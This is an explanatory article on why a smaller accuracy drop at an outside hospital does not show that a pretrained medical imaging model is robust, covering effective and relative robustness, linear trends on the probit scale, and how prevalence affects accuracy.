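# Effective robustness and internal accuracy in the external validation of pretrained medical imaging models

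## Why a smaller accuracy drop at an outside hospital does not show robustness

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data from a new source, relative to the performance expected from its results on familiar data. Computer vision researchers developed the measure around 2020 using photographs of everyday objects. Drops in performance on new data are more serious in medicine, where a model that reads scans well at the hospital that supplied its training images often reads them less well elsewhere.

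Most medical imaging models are neural networks, which learn a task from thousands of example images with known diagnoses. Developers usually hold back some patients from the same source and test the finished model on them to measure its internal, or in-distribution (ID), accuracy. External validation repeats the test on patients from a hospital, scanner or country absent from the training data to measure external, or out-of-distribution (OOD), accuracy. The accuracy drop is internal accuracy minus external accuracy. "Accuracy" can refer to several scores in this literature. The most common in diagnosis is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

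Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data. The patients, the equipment, the mix of diseases or the way doctors assigned the labels can differ, and several of these usually change at once. In *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used X-rays from one Chinese hospital to train models to tell benign bone tumours from other bone tumours, then tested the models on patients from three other centres. Benign tumours made up 37% of cases at the first hospital and 77% at the others. The outside patients were six years younger on average, and their images had markedly higher contrast.

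Performance usually drops at an outside hospital. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched the literature from January 2015 to April 2021 and found 83 studies with external validation, covering 86 algorithms. Performance fell at the outside site for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop.

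These figures are rough because the studies differed too much in disease, scan type and performance measure for Yu and colleagues to pool them, and because the external datasets were typically the smaller ones, which adds noise. Publication bias may also have excluded some failures. The sample is a small minority of the field. Gao points out in *Exploring Model Generalizability* that only 83 of the 6,018 papers the reviewers considered used external data. A later and much smaller review by Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to 2025 and found a median drop in AUC of only about 0.03.

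### Pretraining, and two explanations for a small drop

Labelled scans are scarce, so developers usually train a network on a large general dataset first (pretraining) and then train it further on the medical task (fine-tuning). The pretraining dataset is often ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, but it can also be medical. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, which holds 1.35 million annotated medical images from about 132,000 patients. Pretraining can also use images without labels. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks pretrained on huge collections of unlabelled web images. A model with pretraining broad enough to serve many later tasks is called a foundation model.

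Pretrained models often lose less accuracy at an outside hospital than models trained from scratch. One explanation is that they learned features of disease from pretraining that stay predictive across scanners and populations, which would be robustness in the sense people care about. The other is that pretraining makes a model better at its task, better models tend to do better everywhere, and the smaller drop accompanies the higher internal accuracy.

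Results on ordinary photographs make the second explanation plausible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard benchmarks and found that models with higher accuracy on the old test set generally lost less on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 12.5. If medical models behave similarly, we should expect an accurate model to show a small drop.

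### Ranking by drop and ranking by external accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. Model A's accuracy falls from 0.80 internally to 0.75 externally, and Model B's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. Model B is slightly more accurate externally, but Model A has a much smaller drop, 0.05 against 0.14.

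The same disagreement appears in data from real hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one chest X-ray model on images from the US National Institutes of Health, another on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a third on both, then tested all three on patients from Indiana. From the internal test to the Indiana test, AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725 for the first model, from 0.802 to 0.756 for the second, and from 0.931 to 0.815 for the third. The drops are 0.025, 0.046 and 0.116, so judging robustness by the smallest drop would rank the models in the reverse order of their AUC in Indiana.

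The example has problems that are typical of medical data. The Indiana test set was small, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.644 to 0.807 for the first model, 0.745 to 0.885 for the third). Each model also had a different internal test set. A high score was easy to reach on the one for the third (joint) model, where ranking patients only by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. Part of that model's large drop may therefore reflect an inflated internal score.

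Taori and colleagues call internal accuracy a confounder. Pretraining changes internal accuracy, which is correlated with external accuracy, so a raw comparison of external results mixes pretraining's effect on robustness with its effect on internal accuracy. A statistician might prefer the term "mediator", since pretraining raises internal accuracy, but the remedy is much the same. Subtracting external accuracy from internal accuracy does not solve the problem, because the drop is a fair measure only if models are expected to lose the same amount whatever their internal accuracy. On Recht and colleagues' test sets, models with different internal accuracies lost different amounts.

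### Effective and relative robustness

The remedy is to ask what external accuracy one should expect from a model with a given internal accuracy, and to count only the surplus. Write acc₁(f) for the internal accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its external accuracy. Let β(x) be the external accuracy that one would expect at internal accuracy x, judging by a set of baseline models, which lack the pretraining under test. In practice β is a line fitted to the results of those models, the baseline line. Effective robustness is then

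ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the baseline line has ρ = 0. A model above the line does better outside than its internal accuracy predicts.

The definition also gives the exact relation between robustness and the drop. Since acc₂(f) equals β(acc₁(f)) + ρ(f),

drop(f) = [acc₁(f) − β(acc₁(f))] − ρ(f).

The bracketed term is the drop expected at that internal accuracy. A small observed drop can come from a small expected drop or from a large ρ, and we can't tell which from the observed drop alone.

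Suppose the baseline line is β(x) = 1.5x − 0.50. The expected drop is 0.10 at an internal accuracy of 0.80 and 0.05 at 0.90. The table adds two invented models to A and B. Model C is trained from scratch, and model D is the same network after pretraining.

| Model | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Drop | Predicted external accuracy | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
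| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| C, from scratch | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D, pretrained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |

Pretraining halved the accuracy drop, from 0.10 for model C to 0.05 for model D, but did not increase effective robustness. Models A and D have the same drop, but only A does better at the outside hospital than expected from its internal accuracy.

D is still a much better model than C, and ρ does not register the improvement. For that Taori and colleagues define a second quantity. If f′ is the model that results from applying some intervention to f, its relative robustness is the change in external accuracy:

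τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Going from C to D, τ is +0.15. Like the drop, τ splits into two parts:

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first part is the gain that comes with higher internal accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. For C and D, the first part accounts for the whole 0.15. Any other method that raised internal accuracy to 0.90 and left the model on the line, such as training on more data from the same hospital, would have produced the same gain.

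A useful intervention needs both τ and ρ above zero, because either one can mislead by itself. A positive τ may reflect internal accuracy alone, as it does for D, and a model can have a positive ρ even though it has become worse. For example, an intervention that turned D into A would raise effective robustness from 0 to 0.05 but lower external accuracy by 0.10. Taori and colleagues found real cases among models trained on images deliberately altered to fool them. They used a test that scores each model on its worst frame from a short run of similar video frames. On that test, versions of a standard network, ResNet50, trained this way had an average ρ of +4.3 percentage points and an average τ of −8.5. They were more accurate on the shifted images than their internal accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50.

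A hospital choosing one model to install should compare external accuracy, because its patients gain nothing from ρ. It should choose D over A, and B over A if the 0.01 difference is more than noise. It needs the accuracy on its own patients, preferably at the cut-off it will use in practice, because the AUC can hide large changes in sensitivity or specificity. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a model for finding neck fractures on CT kept its sensitivity in an older group of trauma patients (85% internally, 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means many more false alarms. Effective robustness matters more to people who build or study models and need to know whether pretraining does something that other ways of raising accuracy do not.

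### How developers defend pretrained models

Few published claims that medical foundation models are robust come near this standard. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined over 50 such models, including language models as well as imaging ones. The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models. Only 9.8% were evaluated on data from external sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. For 31.4% there was no robustness assessment at all.

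Xian and colleagues object that consistency is a weak guarantee because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. If two datasets hardly differ, similar scores on them prove little. Even when the datasets do differ, consistent performance only means that the drop in accuracy is small, which doesn't show whether the model is robust or just accurate.

The bone tumour study has a large external dataset, but the same question remains open. With ResNet50, replacing ImageNet pretraining with RadImageNet pretraining raised the external AUC from 0.669 to 0.738, a τ of +0.069, but it raised the internal AUC by nearly as much, from 0.723 to 0.785. With InceptionV3, the external AUC rose from 0.677 to 0.703 and the internal AUC from 0.724 to 0.774, so medical pretraining made the drop larger. Li and colleagues describe the RadImageNet model as more robust, partly because of a separate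 test in which they shifted the box drawn around each tumour by up to 30%. That test concerns careless outlining of the tumour rather than a change of hospital. Effective robustness can't be estimated from these results either, because the two ImageNet models have almost identical internal AUCs, too close together to define a usable baseline line. The internal test set also held only 95 patients, too few to measure differences of this size precisely.

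A similar doubt applies to the much larger chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, which used 816,183 images from seven datasets. DINOv3, the newest of the three starting points tested, performed best in adults at the higher image resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, and it kept that lead in external validation. This result supports choosing DINOv3 as a starting point, but the same lead would appear if DINOv3 raised internal accuracy and external accuracy rose with it along the baseline line.

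Internal accuracy cannot explain a difference in external accuracy between models that score almost the same internally. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) left three pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from India. The internal AUCs ranged from 0.980 to 0.985. On photographs from a French hospital, MedSigLIP, pretrained on many kinds of medical image with accompanying text, reached 0.915. EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on ImageNet, fell to 0.745, and RETFound, pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images, fell to 0.697. When internal accuracies match, the baseline line predicts the same external accuracy for every model, so the differences in external AUC are also the differences in effective robustness, and they can be calculated without fitting the line.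 MedSigLIP's advantage over RETFound is about 0.22, but it is less clear how much of this comes from pretraining, because MedSigLIP also received images with four times as many pixels.

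## How internal accuracy predicts external accuracy in general computer vision

The line used as the baseline comes from a study of whether robustness techniques for image classifiers work on real photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, in which the researchers altered existing test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or deliberate attacks. Others were natural shifts, which used unmodified photographs from a new source. Testing a model at an outside hospital is a natural shift in this sense.

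They fitted the line to 78 standard models, which were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, without special robustness techniques. The fit was close on most of the natural shifts. R², the share of the variation in external accuracy that the line explains, rounded to 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

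Another 86 models used a technique intended to make them robust, such as training on altered images or changing the network's design. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Several worked well on synthetic shifts, but the benefit rarely carried over to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to deliberate attacks. Adding artificial noise to a hospital's own scans may be an equally poor substitute for scans from another hospital.

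Training on more data was the main exception, but it didn't help consistently. On the shifts between datasets, effective robustness (ρ) reached 2.1 percentage points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000, and 1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Training on Google's collection of 300 million images gave a ρ of 1.1 for one network and −0.23 for another, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation. The gains were also small. The network with a ρ of 1.1 cut the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

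Taori and colleagues then shrank the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, and separately reduced the number of classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not. This suggests that adding images of the same kind improves accuracy without improving effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

### Straight lines on the probit scale

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends. They trained models independently on data from one source, tested each on held-out images from that source and on images from another, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The study covers more than 3,000 models, from recent neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests.

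The points fall on a straight line only if the axes are rescaled. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 84% to 97.7% is then about as long as the step from 50% to 84%, despite covering far fewer percentage points. On the ordinary scale, a rising straight line must fail near the top because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the probit scale has no upper limit.

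On this scale the baseline line has the form

β(x) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(x) + b),

where a is the slope and b the intercept. The line converts back to an ordinary accuracy before the subtraction, so ρ is still in percentage points. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, a close relative that gives much the same results.

The fits in Miller and colleagues' study include these:

| Training source | External test | R² | Models |
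|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the same collection process | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

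On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied model size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. All of these changes moved models along the line (R² of 0.99 in each experiment). The result was the same for the satellite images.

Some shifts gave no such line, including CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images and tissue slides from a new hospital, the shift closest to medicine.

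### Why a line appears at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a line has to appear. There are two equally common classes, and each image is a list of d numbers. In the training source, one class scatters around a point μ and the other around −μ, with spread σ in every direction. At the external source the spread becomes γσ and the centres move to ±μ′, where

μ′ = αμ + sΔ.

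The factor α strengthens or weakens the original signal. Δ is a random direction of length one, and s is the size of the movement in that direction. (The paper writes β for s, a letter already in use here for the baseline.)

A linear classifier multiplies the image by a list of weights θ and picks the class from the sign of the result. How often it is right depends on the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, counted in units of the spread. On the probit scale, internal accuracy equals exactly that distance:

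Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Repeating the calculation with the shifted centre and spread gives

Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) + (s/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

Without the last term, the two probit accuracies would be exactly proportional, with slope α/γ. The slope falls below 1 when the signal weakens or the spread grows. The last term depends on the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift Δ. A classifier trained only on internal data has no information about Δ, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the cosine is close to zero.

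Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most

(s/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000 and a slope of 0.7. If s/γσ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.004 on the probit scale, or a tenth of a percentage point at an internal accuracy of 90%. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line in the simulation.

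Real photographs are not two round clouds of points, so this model illustrates the linear trend more than it explains it. It predicts that the trend will hold if the spread grows in proportion in every direction and fail if the shape of the spread changes. The researchers tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

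### How the drop changes along one line

The accuracy drop can also be misleading when the slope is 0.7. Every model in this table lies exactly on the line, so each has an effective robustness of zero.

| Internal accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | External accuracy | Drop, in points | External ÷ internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.589 | 72.2% | 7.8 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% | 8.5 | 0.91 |
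| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% | 4.2 | 0.96 |

The drop from internal to external accuracy grows until internal accuracy reaches about 88%, then shrinks. If pretraining raised a model's internal accuracy from 90% to 99%, the drop would halve and external accuracy would rise by 13.3 points, with no change in effective robustness. If pretraining instead raised internal accuracy from 80% to 90%, the drop would grow slightly, and a reader who judged by the drop would conclude that pretraining had done harm.

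The choice of scale also affects measured effective robustness. A straight line drawn on the ordinary scale through the models at 80% and 90% internal accuracy predicts an external accuracy of 89.9% for the model at 99%. That model would then appear to have 4.9 points of effective robustness, all of which would be due to error in the baseline.

The last column shows why it matters how a paper defines "effective robustness." *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as external accuracy divided by internal accuracy. For models on this line, that ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.96 while the distance from the line stays at zero. The two definitions rank models identically when internal accuracies match, as they do in most of that paper's main comparisons. When internal accuracies differ, the rankings can differ too, as the paper acknowledges, and in those cases it also reports the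 distance from the line.

### Two outcomes of pretraining

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on three of their datasets and compared them with models trained from scratch. Pretraining raised both internal and external accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the pretrained models fell on the same line as the others, so they gained no effective robustness. On the wildlife camera images, they followed a different line.

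Miller and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from viewpoint. ImageNet contains photos of objects from many angles, while each wildlife camera takes pictures from one fixed position, so the training cameras may cover a narrow range of views. A network that has already learned to recognise animals from any angle may cope better with a camera in a new place. That ability would be of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. Miller and colleagues did not test this idea, and they also suggest lighting, object pose and background as possible explanations.

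The wildlife result is also less clear than the other two. The line for models trained from scratch has an R² of only 0.536, so it predicts external accuracy poorly. Any distance measured from it is therefore uncertain. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small during fine-tuning, also changed the relation between internal and external accuracy.

The Gaussian model shows how both outcomes are possible. The line depends on the weights θ being unrelated to the shift Δ. If the pretraining data contain information about the shift, the weights can lean towards Δ, which makes the last term in the equation positive. If the cosine between θ and Δ is 0.3 and s/γσ is still 0.5, the term adds 0.15 on the probit scale. A model with 90% internal accuracy then reaches 85.2% externally instead of 81.5%, for a ρ of +3.7 points. With 100,000 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have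 a cosine of about 0.003. If the pretraining data contain no information about the shift, the cosine therefore stays near zero and the model stays on the line, however large the dataset is.

In medicine, this would mean that pretraining images help robustness if they already vary in the ways that hospitals differ, such as in contrast or scanner type. This hypothesis needs to be tested for each shift, since the same ImageNet pretraining gave different results on wildlife and satellite images.

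Fine-tuning itself affects the relationship between internal and external accuracy. Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 photographs without any training on CIFAR-10. The accuracies of these models fell on a different line from the usual one, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets but still below it. The drop therefore seems to come partly from training on the internal data and partly from the new images being harder. Concurrent work that Miller and colleagues cite found that models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds.

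### Whether larger pretraining leaves the line

The strongest claims of effective robustness concern CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on captioned images and that can classify a photograph by matching it to a written description. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the model had high effective robustness with no training on ImageNet. Once adapted to ImageNet, CLIP had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models.

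Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, question even the original advantage. ImageNet accuracy is internal accuracy for models trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from other images. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was based on accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the models that looked more robust had low accuracy on the images used for the baseline because they had been trained on different data, so the baseline predicted low accuracy for them under distribution shift.

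They correct this by predicting external accuracy from both internal accuracies at once, which turns the baseline from a line into a plane. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average ρ across four external test sets fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. For the YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicted external accuracy much better. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison with LAION models.

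This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's reported robustness was previously unmeasured accuracy on a second source. However, some CLIP models made by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning kept 4.68 points, and Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about them. Their evaluation method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which developers of large models often keep private. A medical foundation model pretrained on scans from several hospitals poses the same problem, since the hospital that supplied its fine-tuning data is only one of its sources.

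Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) report the largest comparison for fine-tuned models in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch and compared 55 pretrained models with it. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. No pretrained model exceeded 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but some of the same models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings.

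Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what is new in the external data. They prove that fine-tuning a simple classifier fully determines its weights in every direction in which the training examples vary and leaves the starting weights unchanged in the other directions. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's predictions only on inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. They then built four artificial shifts to test whether neural networks behave the same way. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when a colour tint was linked to certain classes in training but not in the external data, or when only the class frequencies changed. It gave a lot when the external images had a tint absent from training or were upside down.

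Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. If the rule holds for hospitals, pretraining should help more when the outside scanner produces unfamiliar images than when only the mix of diseases differs. The results on satellite images fit the rule only loosely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some effective robustness on these images from CLIP pretraining, while Miller and colleagues had found none from ImageNet pretraining. The difference may come from the pretraining data, though the two studies also used different baseline models.

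More recent work doesn't suggest that size alone raises a model's external accuracy above what its internal accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images in gradual steps, found smaller accuracy drops in larger models. In one family of networks, however, the correlation between size and external accuracy was −0.358 after adjusting for internal accuracy. The larger networks did better on the altered images because they were more accurate in general, but they did slightly worse than smaller networks with the same internal accuracy.

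Similar caution applies outside imaging. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every model it tested lost performance under shift, regardless of pretraining. On one dataset, internal AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.74, while external scores varied more widely. This wider variation may reflect real differences in robustness. However, the paper compares models with the diagonal where internal and external performance are equal, not with a baseline trend line, so the overall drop isn't evidence against effective robustness.

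Some of the external test sets may also no longer be external to the models' training data. *LAION-C* (2025) describes the older test sets as less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) says much the same of several standard benchmarks for CLIP, and suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar images. If so, a model could score above the line because it had already seen images like those in the test set.

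### When the line bends or reverses

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to similarity between models. Two classifiers usually agree on more images than their accuracies alone would imply. Assuming this similarity, they prove that accuracies on two datasets must follow a linear trend unless the shift between the datasets is large. A near-perfect linear trend between ImageNet and a replication of it is therefore weak evidence for one across hospitals with very different patients and equipment.

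Agreement between models on internal data is also linearly related to their agreement on external data. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to estimate external accuracy where nobody has diagnosed the cases. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) shows that this pattern appears even in linear classifiers.

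The line relating internal to external accuracy can also slope downwards, so that the models with the best internal accuracy have the worst external accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels with a misleading feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then weakened that link in the external test. Better internal accuracy still went with better external accuracy when up to 15% of the training labels were wrong, but the relation reversed at 20% and 25%. They also trained more than 400 networks in various configurations on satellite images where the region partly predicted the label. The relation was positive with clean labels. Heavy label noise reversed it, but only in networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones.

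When the researchers stopped training on the noisy satellite labels earlier or constrained the networks more, internal and external accuracy stayed positively related, though less strongly than with clean labels. In a simulation with noisy labels, a larger training set raised internal accuracy but lowered external accuracy. The experiments used high noise levels and artificial misleading features, but mislabelled scans and hospital-specific cues are familiar problems in medical data.

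*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a related case, in which data come from several sources and the link between source and label changes after training. Internal accuracy on the worst-performing group did not reliably predict external worst-group accuracy, but the size of the change in that link did. The comparison covers only five runs with different random seeds, which may be too few to show a linear relationship.

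Where internal accuracy does predict external accuracy, the test set may not be exposing models' reliance on spurious features, meaning cues that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies cows by the grass around them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance. When those conditions hold, the linear relationship between internal and external accuracy disappears. Most of the standard test sets the researchers audited still show that relationship, and they conclude that those sets do not test for spurious features properly.

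Effective robustness (ρ) is a model's external accuracy minus the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to internal and external accuracy, so it can be measured reliably only when that line fits well. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, though, a high R² may also mean that the chosen external data did not test the models' reliance on the shortcuts that matter most.

A strong overall correlation between internal and external accuracy can hide images within a single external dataset for which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained almost 3,000 models on wildlife photographs from three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. Across all the external images, the correlation was 0.89. The researchers then searched for the images with the most negative correlation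 and found a set of up to 1,000, about 16% of the total, for which it was −0.77. These images tended to show partly hidden animals or infrared scenes, while the rest looked more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight. The researchers also found such subsets in chest X-rays.

A search for subsets that reverse the correlation will tend to find some, so the authors chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation in another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Average accuracy still follows the line, but at an outside hospital a model can match or beat the baseline over all patients while a sizeable group of them would be better served by a model with lower internal accuracy.

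## Choosing the hospitals, labels and metric to compare

A drop in accuracy on new ImageNet photographs is fairly easy to interpret. Taori and colleagues used only natural shifts whose test sets people had thoroughly checked for wrong labels. When a new test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured internal accuracy on those same classes. People also classify the photographs in ImageNet-V2 about as accurately as those in the original test set. An ideal classifier should therefore show no substantial gap in accuracy, so most of the gap in practice is due to the classifier.

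A drop in performance between hospitals can have causes that have little to do with the model. Patients, equipment, labelling and prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) can all differ, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* also lists changes in how a disease appears in the body. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found all five kinds of change relevant when it applied its Duke University models to data from two other sources. The malignant share of test cases was 36 of 78 at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in the third dataset. The third dataset has only two benign cases, so it can hardly support a comparison of models on any metric.

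The baseline line removes some of these effects. If the external scans are harder for every model, the whole line is lower and effective robustness (ρ) stays the same. But the line cannot correct for anything that changes the external performance of two models with equal internal accuracy by different amounts, as prevalence and decision thresholds both do when the metric is accuracy.

Researchers should also decide in advance which change they want the external hospital to test. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reviewed 90 publications and found that about a third of the quantities the studies set out to measure were vaguely defined. Researchers can check how much two groups of patients differ with a membership model, which predicts a patient's group from the patient's characteristics. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal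 disorders* used one and treated an AUC near 0.5 as a sign that the groups were similar. This check is less informative for images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to recognise which public dataset a chest X-ray came from, and it was right almost every time, but datasets that differ only in image processing might give the same result.

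### Accuracy changes with prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If π is the prevalence,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

The table applies this to two models whose sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. It also gives F1, a common score that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged patients who have the disease).

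| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 10% prevalence | Accuracy at 40% | F1 at 10% | F1 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 81% | 84% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 89% | 86% | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Neither model's ability to distinguish patients with the disease from those without it changes at the second hospital, yet one gains three points of accuracy and the other loses three. The models differ only in how readily they flag a patient, but on a plot of external against internal accuracy they would appear to differ in robustness.

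*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured how prevalence affects performance metrics in 30 medical image tasks, from X-rays to endoscopy. All images for a task came from one dataset, and only the class frequencies in the test set changed, up to a ratio of 10 to 1. Compared with a balanced test set, accuracy changed by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46, while AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) held steady. A study that has to use accuracy can therefore recompute it for both hospitals at one fixed prevalence.

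The AUC avoids the problem because it compares one diseased patient with one healthy patient at a time, so the number of each doesn't matter. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that if diseased patients have the same distribution of images at both hospitals, and healthy patients do too, then sensitivity and specificity are the same at every threshold, and so is the AUC.

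This condition suits diagnosis, where the disease causes what appears on the scan, better than prognosis, where a patient's present characteristics cause the later outcome. In prognosis, a model's AUC can be lower at a hospital with a narrower range of patients even if the model is still correct. In a collection of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the relative change in AUC at external validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This evidence is weak because only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models.

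Diagnosis doesn't always meet the condition either. Systematic reviews find that sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence, probably because hospitals that see more disease also see different stages of it. Large tumours, for example, are easier to find than small ones. Clinical researchers call the make-up of the patient group its case mix and have long known that it affects the AUC.

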